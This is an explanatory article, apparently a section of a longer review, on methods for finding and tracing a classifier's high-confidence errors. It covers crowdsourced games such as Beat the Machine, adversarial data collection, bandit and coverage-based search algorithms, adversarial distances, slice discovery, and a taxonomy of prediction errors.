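In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) had already studied how to use human effort when one class is extremely rare, also in online advertising. People can search the web for examples of the rare class instead of labelling whatever the system supplies.

Ipeirotis describes how this approach stalls. Workers had no incentive to find new kinds of page, so their submissions grew more alike and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well in cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold back part of the data and test the classifier on it, because the held-back pages were of the same kinds as the rest. But it made high-confidence errors on kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

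Attenberg and colleagues therefore switched to paying people on Mechanical Turk to find pages that the existing classifier got wrong. They made this task a game called Beat the Machine, and it took them four designs to make the game work.

In the first, players submitted web addresses and received 1 cent for every five, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had mislabelled. Separately recruited judges decided the true class of each page. But the judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether their approach was working.

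The second design showed players the classifier's answer immediately. If they thought it was wrong, they could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once the judges agreed. Players soon learned that harmless pages the classifier flagged as hate speech were much easier to find than hate speech it passed as harmless, so they submitted mostly false alarms. Others cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming the classifier was wrong about all of them.

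The third design split the game into two tasks: finding offensive pages that the classifier labelled benign, and finding benign pages that it labelled offensive. Players found this easier to understand, and the system could reject many useless submissions without a judge. For example, when the task was to find missed hate speech, it could reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech.

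The fourth design tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so an error at 75% earned proportionally less than one at close to 100%. Players also got a small bonus for a page the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hate-speech page that scored 60%.

Paying people more when the classifier is more confident in its error still doesn't reward them for finding new kinds of error. Ipeirotis reports that once people found one kind of error, they kept looking for more of the same, and gives multilingual pornography as an example. He outlines a scheme that rewards people most for a confident error of a new kind, less for a confident error of a known kind, and least for a page on which the classifier is already uncertain. Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, describes a scheme that pays $1 for beating the machine and a tenth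 of a cent if the machine "already knows".

### How often did players win?

Attenberg and colleagues tested the game on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with stratified random sampling, a standard quality check that divides the range of scores into equal bins and draws the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds more errors than simple random sampling because it takes a larger share of its pages from the bins where the classifier is uncertain, which contain few pages.

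| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among players' submissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | just over 25% | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% | 3.0 |

The errors also differed in severity. In a quarter of the errors that players found, or six or seven per 100 submissions, the classifier had labelled an objectionable page benign with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample lay near the decision boundary. Sampling more heavily from the uncertain bins would have raised the 9% and 16% figures, but only by adding more errors near the boundary.

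Ipeirotis reports a much larger advantage for the players, an error rate 10 to 100 times the base rate. This is consistent with the table because the stratified sample already contained far more errors than ordinary traffic does.

The game was also cheap. A hundred hate-speech submissions would cost at most $13.50 in bonuses for the 27 errors and 20 cents in base pay. Having an intern judge each page once at the rate above would add $7.50, for a total of about 80 cents per error. This figure excludes the cost of building the system and the small bonuses for uncertain pages. It can't be compared directly with the $96 or more that random sampling needs to find one missed page, because Attenberg and colleagues don't give separate results for their two tasks. Some of the 27 errors may also be false alarms.

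### Are the errors players find isolated or systematic?

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the errors players found formed coherent groups. They trained a new model on those errors to separate the offensive pages the classifier had missed from the benign pages it had flagged. If the errors had nothing in common, the new model would have had no pattern to learn and would have done badly on pages held out from training.

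The model trained on the players' pages did well. A model trained the same way on the stratified sample also learned something, but less, as one would expect from ambiguous pages. Neither model did well on the other's pages. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that players had found whole areas that the classifier got systematically wrong and that random sampling had missed.

The test supports this conclusion, but part of the pattern could come from how players search. Players who find a kind of page that fools the classifier keep looking for more like it, so their submissions may include many near-copies of the same page. If near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, a model can do well in cross-validation even if the classifier's errors on the web are much more varied. Keeping all of one player's pages, or all pages from one website, in the same set would reduce this problem.

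Learnable errors can still be hard to repair. Ipeirotis reports that the team could not add them to the existing classifier without making it worse overall. But the team could use what it had learned to recognise the kinds of page the classifier was likely to get wrong. A firm could send those pages to a person, whatever score the classifier gave them.

### What can't the success rates show?

A success rate of 27% doesn't measure how often the classifier errs on the firm's traffic, because players choose pages they expect it to get wrong. The rate would stay high even if such pages almost never appeared in that traffic. It also doesn't measure the relative importance of different errors. Players might submit 200 examples of one kind and five of another because the first kind is easier to look up.

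The denominator of the success rate is also unclear, because players saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page and could try many pages but submit only the promising ones. Someone who tried 50 pages to find one error would have a success rate of 2% per page tried and perhaps 100% per page submitted. The comparison with stratified sampling also leaves out time, and finding a page takes longer than labelling one that a system supplies. The 2011 paper gives percentages without the number of submissions, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

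To measure how common an error is, one would next search the web for pages similar to those that players found, a step Ipeirotis lists among the team's plans. Suppose a model trained on the players' finds picks out 400 similar pages per million, and inspectors check a random 200 of them and find ten missed hate-speech pages, or 5%. The 400 pages would then contain about 20 missed pages, roughly two-fifths of the 50 per million that the classifier in the earlier arithmetic misses. Inspectors would also find one missed page for every 20 they checked, instead of one for every 20,000.

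Counting the errors that players find cannot show which errors remain. Players look where they can imagine a failure, so a blind spot that none of them thinks of stays hidden however much the game pays. Recruiting people with different knowledge helps. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science about a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. Independent financial analysts propose cases for it that nobody has caught yet or that others might not anticipate. An analyst can think of a scheme that is missing from the records, although an invented case may never occur in practice. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines crowd workers with an algorithm that helps direct the search.

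The judges' standards also matter, since a page counts as an error only if they disagree with the classifier. In one of Ipeirotis's examples of biased labelling, the chief executive of AdSafe, the advertising-safety company that supported the research, rated 80% of the sites suitable for everyone as needing parental guidance and all of the parental-guidance sites as restricted. If he had been the judge, players could have won by submitting mild pages that the classifier had labelled correctly by other people's standards.

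### Fixed collections and moving targets

Beat the Machine let players search the whole web. CATS4ML, a public competition that Google researchers ran in early 2021, limited the search to photographs in the Open Images Dataset. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted unaltered pictures that people can interpret reliably but many models confidently get wrong. They reasoned that such pictures reveal more about failures in everyday use than images manipulated to fool a model.

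Participants submitted images, each paired with one label from a set list. They earned points for a pair if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label. The same image could therefore earn points twice, once for an object the models wrongly detected and once for an object they missed. Averaging favours weaknesses the models share, but it can hide an error that only one of them makes.

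*Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (Android Police, 2021) describes the kinds of picture the organisers had in mind. Some show rare things, such as an unusual breed of dog. Others are tricky because of the angle or framing, although the context makes the answer obvious to a person. For example, a ring of dough with frosting is more likely to be a doughnut than a bagel. A picture can also be both, such as one of a racing car seen from an odd angle through the shimmer of a hot track.

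According to *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), ten people entered, eight from universities and two from industry. They submitted 13,683 valid pairs, nearly 1,400 each on average. A pair was valid if its label was on the competition's list, so 13,683 is the number of attempts, not confirmed errors. Accounts of the competition differ: Aroyo and Paritosh mention 24 labels, while *Is a picture of a bird a bird* counts 23. The latter gives the dataset version as 4, but *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* gives it as 6. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* also reports that the organisers drew a list of failure modes from about 13,000 submissions and built a test set from them.

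The competition shows that a few motivated people can produce thousands of candidates from a public dataset. It doesn't show that their intuition beats random selection. Testing that would require a comparison group of random image-label pairs judged by the same raters. Some disagreements between raters and models also depend on what a label means. For example, if a photograph shows a painting of a bird, whether the label "bird" is an error depends on the classifier's purpose.

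A fixed test set also goes out of date. Once developers have trained a new model to handle the failures in it, a good result is no longer good evidence about the failures that remain. Dynabench, a platform from Facebook's AI research laboratory, addresses this by collecting new examples repeatedly. People write examples to defeat the current model, developers retrain it on them, and people then try to defeat the new version.

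*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which included members of the same laboratory, applied this method to hate speech. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries, of which about 15,000 were variations designed to challenge the model. Because annotators wrote the text themselves, they avoided the main obstacle in Beat the Machine, where players first had to find a suitable page. However, the entries show what annotators could think of, which may differ from what people post.

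Hateful entries make up 54% of the dataset, compared with less than 0.1% of web pages by Attenberg and colleagues' estimate. The high share is useful for training, but a classifier's scores on such data do not apply to ordinary traffic. Suppose a classifier trained on data with this mix gives an entry a score of 0.95 for hate speech, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. In the dataset, the odds of hate speech before reading an entry are 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. In traffic with 0.1% hate speech, they are about 0.001, roughly 1,170 times lower. Dividing 19 by 1,170 gives odds of 0.016, so the probability is about 1.6% rather than 95%. This correction assumes that hateful entries look the same in the dataset as in traffic, and that harmless entries do too, which is not true when the dataset's entries are deliberately difficult.

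### Can users report the errors instead?

People who use a classifier every day come across its errors without searching for them. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) proposed collecting users' short written descriptions of how or why a model failed. A user might report that a smartwatch miscounted steps on a treadmill, or that a face detector missed someone standing outdoors.

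Such reports resemble the bug reports that software companies collect, but a single one is less useful. A bug report can lead a programmer to the faulty line of code. One wrong prediction may be a random error, so a developer needs several reports of the same failure before suspecting a pattern. Beat the Machine produced individual errors quickly but, as Cabrera and colleagues point out, did not group them into descriptions that a developer could check.

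The Deblinder program arranges hundreds or thousands of reports on a map by the words they contain, so similar complaints appear together. The developer reads a group, writes a hypothesis and tests it, either by finding similar images or by altering an image to see whether the prediction changes. Free text has an advantage over methods that search existing columns of data, because a hypothesis can involve an action or a setting that nobody recorded as a feature.

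For their main test, Cabrera and colleagues trained a neural network to detect eyeglasses in photographs from a collection of more than 160,000 pictures of celebrities. It was right more than 99% of the time, but even a 0.5% error rate would mean 800 errors in 160,000 photographs, too many for a developer to sort by eye. Cabrera and colleagues interviewed ten AI practitioners and had them try the program, and report that the practitioners found consistent failures with evidence to support them. Collecting more data from the groups the practitioners identified also improved the model.

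Cabrera and colleagues imagine the detector at an airport, where travellers must take off their glasses for a passport photograph and can report mistakes at the machine. In the study, crowd workers wrote the reports. Real travellers would have more reason to report being wrongly stopped for wearing glasses than to report that the machine missed their glasses and let them through. Their reports would then be mostly of false alarms, as the players' submissions were in the second design of Beat the Machine, but for a different reason.

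Users must also be able to recognise an error. Cabrera and colleagues limit the method to cases where people understand the input and see the model's output directly. A traveller knows whether she is wearing glasses, but a patient can't tell from an X-ray whether "no pneumonia" is wrong. People who have learned to accept high-confidence answers are also the least likely to question or report high-confidence errors, which are the most important ones to report.

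### Can language models take the players' place?

Raju (2025), an independent researcher, presents another version of the game, called "Beat the Machine", for finding systematic errors in predictive models. Other work replaces some of the people with language models.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked both survey participants and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to explain confident errors made by two smaller models, BERT and Llama 2. The smaller models' tasks were to predict whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same, and whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. Many of the errors were on text that a program had altered by changing words or letters while keeping the meaning, such as by replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a review.

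Participants and GPT-3.5 first suggested why the altered text had caused an error. One person wrote that something haphazard can be intentional, whereas "thoughtless" suggests an unwillingness to try. Participants and GPT-3.5 then proposed a different possible cause, to find undiscovered blind spots, and wrote new examples for both causes. For the same review, GPT-3.5 proposed that the word "hypocrite" might also mislead the classifier, and wrote a review of an invented film whose hero preaches loyalty but betrays his friends.

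Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by an average of 22.37%, compared with 15.78% for people's examples, and GPT-3.5's examples cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks, mainly those more familiar to them. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so current language models might do better. Lippmann and colleagues note that in their main experiments they did not know where the blind spots were, so the fall in errors is only indirect evidence that the explanations were right.

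The people and GPT-3.5 both started from known mistakes, on examples whose true labels the researchers already had. This is easier than finding one missed page among 20,000 that nobody has labelled. A language model could also play the original game by writing inputs and checking the classifier's answers, but someone would still have to judge which answers were wrong. If the same language model did the judging, it might share the classifier's blind spots, because both may have learned from similar text, and so accept the errors the game is supposed to find.

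## How can an algorithm choose which confident predictions people should check?

An algorithm can use the labels people have already supplied to choose which confident prediction they should check next. If a classifier calls a picture a cat and a person finds that it shows a white dog, the algorithm can move similar pictures up the queue. Researchers have built several such algorithms since 2016, and in their own experiments most found errors faster than random checking. But the researchers had usually planted the errors, and which algorithm looks best depends on what they counted as a useful discovery.

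An algorithm that chooses which predictions people check should find more errors than random checking would. Suppose a classifier has made 5,000 confident predictions and 250 of them are wrong. People who check 1,000 at random will find about 50 errors, the same fraction of the errors as of the predictions they checked. An algorithm can do better only if something in the data helps distinguish the wrong predictions from the right ones.

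### Sorting predictions into groups

The search by Lakkaraju and colleagues treats the classifier as a black box, without access to its training data, and looks only at confident predictions of the critical class. It allows a fixed number of questions to the oracle, and each question earns a utility:

u = 1 − γ × cost, if the prediction is wrong

u = −γ × cost, if the prediction is right

The penalty for checking an item is γ times its effort value, which lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments, γ was 0.2. Every photograph had an effort value of 1, so finding an error earned 0.8 and checking a correct prediction lost 0.2. The effort value of a text rose with its length, because people take longer to read a long review.

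The program first sorts the predictions into groups with similar features and similar scores, on the theory that the classifier probably used the same logic for everything in a group. Each group has a description, such as "contains 'battery' but not 'refund'". The program builds candidate descriptions from combinations of features that often occur together. It penalises descriptions that are long, cover dissimilar inputs, or cover inputs that resemble those in other groups.

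Finding the set of descriptions that covers every prediction with the lowest total penalty would take too long. Instead, the program adds one description at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most remaining predictions per unit of penalty. With N predictions, the total penalty is at most about ln N times the lowest possible. This guarantee is loose, since for 5,000 predictions the limit is about 8.5 times the lowest possible penalty.

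The entropy figures given earlier show that these groups concentrated the errors more than random groups did. They also concentrated the errors more than groups made by k-means, a standard method of clustering similar items.

### Choosing the next group

The program then must choose which group to check next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide his money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has barely tried.

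The program starts by checking one random prediction from each group. After that it always picks the group with the highest sum of two numbers, the average utility so far and a bonus for uncertainty:

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of checks in the group and n is the total across all groups. The bonus is large for groups that people have rarely checked.

A group changes as people check it, because the program never asks about the same prediction twice. It therefore gives older results less weight. If a group had 9 predictions left after an earlier check and has 6 left now, the result of that check gets a weight of 6/9, or 0.67. (The paper's formula gives 6/9, but the sentence that introduces it has the ratio upside down.) For a group of ten in which people have found two errors and then two correct predictions, the weights are:

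| Check | Result | Utility | Predictions left | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 0.8 | 9 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 2 | error | 0.8 | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | correct | −0.2 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 4 | correct | −0.2 | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The plain average of the four utilities is 0.30, and the weighted average is 0.23. The program also adds up the weights instead of counting the checks, so the number of checks falls from 4 to 3.27.

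Suppose the weighted number of checks in all groups is 20. The bonus for this group is then 1.35, and its total is 1.59. Another group, where the only check so far found a correct prediction, has an average of −0.2 but a bonus of 2.45, so its total is 2.25. The program will check the second group next, even though it has yielded no errors, because early in a search the bonus almost always outweighs the results of previous checks.

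The case for the discount is weaker than it looks, because the program draws at random within a group, so early and late errors are equally informative about the predictions that remain. The discount may mainly raise the bonus and so make the program explore more.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on their four datasets with a budget of 20% of the search space. They measured regret, which is how far the total utility falls short of what perfectly informed choices of group would give. Their bandit had the lowest regret on the photographs and on both sets of film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, an existing bandit algorithm that discounts old results at a fixed rate did slightly better with one particular rate, but it was sensitive to the rate chosen.

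The complete method also had lower regret than random checking, checking the least confident predictions first, or checking the inputs least like the training data, even though the last of these had the unfair advantage of using the training data. All four datasets had the built-in gaps or mismatches described earlier, so the results don't show how well the search works in ordinary use.

### Should a search count errors or cover blind spots?

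This utility gives every error the same value, whether it is the hundredth white dog or the first brown one. Bansal and Weld object that a search guided by it will find one blind spot and stay there. The utility also gives no extra value to showing how far a blind spot extends, or to finding an error of a kind that will occur often. Lakkaraju and colleagues had themselves suggested, as future work, that the value of an error could fall once people had found enough of its type.

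Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of errors for how well it covers the whole search space:

U = sum over all predictions x of c(x) × (similarity between x and the nearest error found)

Here c(x) is the confidence score of x. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.

For example, a classifier might make four wrong predictions, each with a score of 0.9, on two nearly identical white dogs and two nearly identical brown dogs. The similarity is 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 between pairs. Finding one white dog gives 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.89. Finding the other white dog then adds only 0.09, but finding a brown dog instead adds 1.53. Under the bandit's utility, the second white dog and the brown dog would add the same amount.

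When each addition to a set is worth less as the set grows, as it is here, a greedy procedure that always takes the biggest immediate gain is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. The standard bound is 1 − 1/e, about 63%. But this guarantee applies only if the procedure already knows where all the errors are, which is what the search is meant to find out.

The usable version has to guess. It multiplies the gain from a prediction, if that prediction is wrong, by the estimated chance that it is wrong. The first estimate comes from the classifier's confidence, and the program updates it for each cluster of similar inputs:

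estimate = (λ × first estimate + errors found) / (λ + checks made)

With λ = 2 and an initial estimate of 0.05, finding two errors in three checks raises the estimate to 0.42. This version has no worst-case guarantee, because any check may find a correct prediction and gain nothing.

Bansal and Weld compared it with the bandit on their own reconstruction of the four datasets. The upper bound in the last column is the greedy procedure's result when run with full knowledge of the errors.

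| Dataset | Gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

These gains are partly due to the choice of measure, because the bandit was not designed to maximise coverage. The pictures are better evidence that the coverage search found more varied errors. Three of the bandit's first five errors on the cats and dogs were similar-looking cats, and most of its finds were striped tabbies near a cage. Bansal and Weld had removed only black cats from the training data, so the tabbies seem to be a cluster that they had not deliberately planted.

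An algorithm can also select predictions for labelling in batches, which suits a team of annotators better than a queue in which each question depends on the last answer. In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) select batches with a determinantal point process, a random sampler that favours sets of dissimilar items. After each round, their method shifts the balance between confirming suspected error patterns and looking for new ones.

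Maurer and Bennette found a problem with the coverage measure. They ran the coverage search 1,000 times on the datasets that Bansal and Weld had published, each time with 100 checks on a random sample of 1,000 predictions. Checking the least confident predictions first achieved higher coverage than the search on all four datasets. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite, but they used larger test sets and fewer checks, and it isn't clear how much of the disagreement these differences explain.

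The formula can produce such a result because it weights each prediction by that prediction's own score and ignores the score of the error that covers it. An error at 0.66 among predictions at 0.99 therefore earns a large reward. Since errors just above the threshold are easier to find than errors at 0.99, a search can do well by collecting many errors near the threshold.

### Searching for overconfidence

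Maurer and Bennette designed their own search to find more errors than the scores imply. They adapted a formula from the planning of warehouses, where each new building should be valuable in itself and close to customers who have none nearby:

W = (sum of ln(1/(1 − c)) over the errors found) − (average distance from each prediction to the nearest error found)

The reward for finding an error is the natural logarithm of the number of predictions people would have to check to find one, assuming the classifier's confidence scores are accurate. At a confidence of 0.95, they would have to check about 20, so the reward is 3.00. It is 1.05 at 0.65 and 4.61 at 0.99. The logarithm keeps the search from using all its checks on extremely rare errors.

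If the scores are accurate, checking a prediction at 0.65 earns more on average (0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37) than checking one at 0.95 (0.05 × 3.00 = 0.15), despite the larger reward for finding an error at 0.95. Predictions at 0.95 become the better choice only if more than about 12% of them are wrong, compared with the 5% that the score implies. The search therefore needs a good estimate of where the classifier is overconfident. It fits a logistic regression to the answers so far, using the features and the confidence score to estimate which predictions are wrong.

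Maurer and Bennette compared four searches with different aims by the ratio of errors found to errors expected. On both sets of film sentences, where overconfidence was worst just above the threshold, the four did about equally well. On the cats and dogs, where overconfidence extended to much higher scores, the new search's median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-confident-first rule. The new search also typically did best on the Amazon reviews. An organisation that doesn't know where its classifier is overconfident would lose little by using the new search, at least on data like these.

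### How easily does the answer change?

All the searches so far learn from labels, so they have little information at the start. An algorithm can also look for confident predictions that lie close to the decision boundary in feature space, which it can do without any true labels. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) measures how much a program has to alter a picture before the classifier changes its answer.

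The program starts with a heavily distorted version of the image that the classifier labels differently. It then takes small random steps back towards the original, keeping only versions that still receive the different label. The average change per pixel between the original and the closest version it finds measures how resistant the original label is to distortion.

More confident predictions generally need larger changes, so Bennette and colleagues fitted a curve of the typical change at each confidence score. They define adversarial distance as:

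adversarial distance = change needed − change typical at that score

People check the pictures with the lowest values first. A picture scored at 0.95 that changes label as easily as most pictures at 0.70 would be near the top of the list. Such a picture is worth checking because the classifier may have based its answer on a fragile feature, such as a light background, even though the picture also contains evidence for the right answer, such as a dog's dark nose.

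Bennette and colleagues created errors in three ways. They removed black cats from the training pictures for a cat and dog classifier, trained a face classifier on colour photographs but tested it on grey ones, and trained a shoe classifier for so long that it fitted its training data too closely. They recalibrated all three classifiers on separate data so that ordinary overconfidence would not explain the results. Each search checked 50 predictions from a sample of 2,000 confident ones, and they repeated this 1,000 times.

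On the cat and dog pictures, the classifier was only slightly overconfident overall, and the other searches found about as many errors as its scores implied. The adversarial search found four times as many errors as the scores implied after 20 checks, and more than twice as many after 50. For example, if the first 20 pictures had an average score of 0.9, the scores would imply two errors, and the search would have found eight. The first six errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which points to the bias in the training data.

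The advantage fell as the search went on, because the adversarial search chose the most suspicious pictures first. It also found fewer errors in total than checking the least confident predictions. It chose pictures with scores similar to those in a random sample, so the errors it found were rarer and less likely to be found another way. Checking the least confident predictions is therefore better for fixing as many mistakes as possible above 0.65 confidence, but not for finding mistakes at 0.95.

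A high ratio in a search does not prove that a classifier is overconfident. Bennette and colleagues prove that an expected ratio above 1 implies overconfidence at some score, but only for a large random sample, whereas a search deliberately selects an unrepresentative sample. The errors it finds may still point to a blind spot in a classifier whose scores are accurate overall.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the concern that a bandit gets stuck in one blind spot. All the search methods, including random checking, spread their checks about equally widely over the data. But the measure of spread included every picture people checked, not only the errors, so a method could score well and still find only one kind of error.

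*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other numerical data. The program runs the classifier on 50,000 artificial inputs and trains a neural network to reproduce its scores. It can then use the network to calculate which small changes to an input will alter the classifier's answer most quickly.

On recordings of speech sounds, the adversarial search soon found twice as many errors as the classifier's confidence scores implied, and it kept up that rate. On film sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident, the adversarial search found about as many errors as the scores implied, and the other searches found fewer. On a set of yeast proteins, all the searches found more errors than the scores implied, and the adversarial search found the most.

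Bennette and colleagues expect the imitation to work less well as the number of features grows, and these datasets had at most ten. They left out categorical features, such as a person's occupation, because it isn't clear what a small change to one would be. They suggest starting with adversarial distance and then passing the errors it finds to a search that learns from labels, such as Maurer and Bennette's, because such a search can be slow to find its first error.

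### A second opinion from another model

A search can also compare a classifier with another model and send the disagreements to people. In *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020) used a large neural network already trained on general photographs. They clustered the pictures by the network's features, with as many groups as there were classes, and asked the oracle about pictures whose group didn't match the classifier's label. They then trained the large network on the answers and repeated the process.

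In these experiments on cats and dogs, a simulated oracle gave the wrong answer at a fixed rate. With 30% of answers wrong, the search found about 320 high-confidence errors, compared with fewer than 200 for the coverage search. This result matters because every method above assumed perfect answers. But people's real mistakes are less random than simulated ones, since a picture that is hard for one person is often hard for others too.

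When Dong and colleagues simulated several judges for each picture instead of one, all the searches found fewer errors because the same budget covered only a third as many pictures. With fewer than 100 questions, their own method did worse than before. Repeating each judgement thus reduces coverage, so an organisation should do it only if single judgements are too unreliable.

The search's identification accuracy was 81% at a confidence threshold of 0.65 and 85% at 0.75, but fell to 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. These figures contradict the paper's description of performance as better at higher thresholds. The large network was much stronger than the five-layer classifier under test, so anyone who has such a network could consider replacing the classifier with it instead of using it to find the classifier's faults.

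### What can people contribute besides labels?

In all these searches, people only answer questions about inputs the algorithm already has, so they can't find errors on other inputs the way players of Beat the Machine could. Vandenhof and Law combined the two approaches in a task called Contradict the Machine.

One program first uses a decision tree to approximate the classifier with short rules. For film reviews, one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The program shows a crowd worker the rule and a review that fits it. If the review is really negative, the worker has found an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it into a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "the best part was leaving". Workers can also give up. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

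Vandenhof and Law tested this with workers on Mechanical Turk and measured utility as errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. Utility was higher than with the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on Amazon food reviews and 68.5% on spam detection in text messages. Both the reviews people recognised as errors and those they rewrote contributed substantially.

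The rules seem to matter more than the bandit that selects them, because choosing a rule at random worked about as well. Showing workers the rules helped a great deal on two datasets but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. When a rule describes the classifier badly, a worker can contradict the rule without fooling the classifier.

The comparison with the earlier bandit is also uneven, because workers could invent new errors, which may never occur in practice, while the bandit had to find errors in a fixed collection. The researchers had again created the errors, this time by discarding a cluster of training data.

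Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, asked people for patterns instead of single examples. According to Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, people state what the errors have in common, and the program uses those patterns to train a second classifier that finds more errors. One observation can then help find many errors. Han and colleagues argue that people would struggle to define such patterns for complex photographs.

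One method uses captions written by people. It ranks the pictures most similar to a given one in two ways, first by the features the classifier uses and then by the nouns in the captions. If the rankings differ sharply, the classifier probably represents the picture differently from the way people do. For example, a classifier that has labels only for zebras, birds and trains may group an aeroplane with birds, while the captions group it with other aeroplanes. One such classifier labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a score of 0.999.

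In each round, the program adds the 100 pictures with the greatest mismatch to the training data, with labels from their captions, and retrains the classifier. Han and colleagues began with three of six classes missing from the training data, so accuracy started at 0.46. It reached 0.83 by the fifth round when they added only pictures from the missing classes, and 0.82 by the tenth round when they added pictures from all six. The classifier's confidence in its remaining errors on the missing classes also fell significantly within the first few rounds, so a check of low-confidence predictions could catch more of them.

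These results depend on favourable conditions. Adding only pictures from the missing classes requires knowing which classes are missing, and organisations are usually trying to find that out. When the program chose from all six classes, 55 of its first 100 pictures came from the missing ones. Those classes made up 51% of the test predictions, so 100 pictures drawn at random would have included about 51 from them.

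Han and colleagues simulated the human input with captions from an existing collection, which had five per picture. For a test set of 1,000 pictures, people would have to write 5,000 captions just so the program could choose 100 pictures. The captions name the main object in most pictures, so comparing those names with the classifier's labels would expose many of the errors directly.

For scene recognition, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, divide the data and sample from it so that people need to describe only part of it. They report detecting confident errors more effectively and more cheaply than earlier methods.

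### Grouping errors into slices

A list of errors doesn't show what the errors have in common. Slice discovery methods search data that people have already labelled for groups of similar examples with unusually high error rates. *ESCAPE* (2023), which presents a visual tool for inspecting systematic errors, describes a recent effort to make these groups coherent in meaning, so that a person can recognise what the examples in each group share.

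Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, are well-known methods for finding groups of similar inputs on which a classifier often makes errors. Spotlight searches a neural network's internal features for a compact region where its errors are concentrated. Domino represents pictures with a model trained on images and text, clusters them by content, true label and the classifier's prediction, and then looks for words that describe each cluster. A developer might then see a description such as "white dogs" instead of a page of photographs.

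Because these methods need labels first, they don't reduce the number of labels needed to find rare errors. If 0.1% of inputs belong to a blind spot, a labelled sample of 2,000 will contain about two, too few to form a group. An organisation could label the predictions chosen by one of the searches above and look for slices among those. A slice found this way would show what the errors have in common, but it wouldn't show how often they occur in use.

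A coherent group of errors can still mislead the person who looks at it. If ten misclassified photographs all show white dogs on grass, a developer could blame the white dogs or the grass. In a small controlled study in 2023, Johnson and colleagues showed people slices from two algorithms and asked them to suggest where an object detector was failing. The slices helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had difficulty forming correct hypotheses from them. A developer should therefore test a suspected cause on new examples before acting on it.

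### When the features can't describe the errors

All of these searches depend on the available features being able to distinguish errors from correct predictions, an assumption that Lakkaraju and colleagues state for their own method. If errors are spread evenly over the groups, the bandit can do no better than picking groups at random.

The search needs a good measure of similarity as well as data that contains the relevant information. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels, which may place a white dog on a sofa closer to a white cat on the same sofa than to a white dog running across a lawn. The pretrained network and the captions in the later methods give better measures of similarity for such pictures because they add knowledge from outside the classifier.

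Word counts have a similar weakness. A rule about "best" and "bad" can't separate sincere praise from sarcasm, since both may use the same words. A search that groups reviews by word counts will mix sarcastic and sincere ones in every group, so finding one sarcastic review won't help it find the next.

A better measure doesn't help if nobody recorded the relevant fact. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses age, symptoms and blood tests, and is confidently wrong about patients who recently returned from a region with an unfamiliar infection. If the records don't include travel, the algorithm can't distinguish these patients from others with the same age, symptoms and test results. People will find these errors no faster than by checking at random until a doctor notices the connection and the hospital starts asking patients about recent travel.

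## How is a confident error traced to its cause?

Two classifiers can make the same confident error for different reasons and need different repairs. One may mislabel white dogs because its training data had none, while another may do so because colour is the only feature it can use. Some tools show which training examples or features an answer depended on, but developers usually have to change the suspected cause and retrain the classifier to confirm it.

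### Four kinds of error

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, classified errors by what would correct them. He proved that every wrong prediction involves at least one of four problems:

| Type | Definition | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling error | A training example has the wrong label | A person checks the label | Correct the label |
| Learner error | A classifier of the chosen kind could get every training example right, but the learning procedure picks a different one | Retrain with a procedure that always finds such a classifier if it exists | Change the procedure or its settings |
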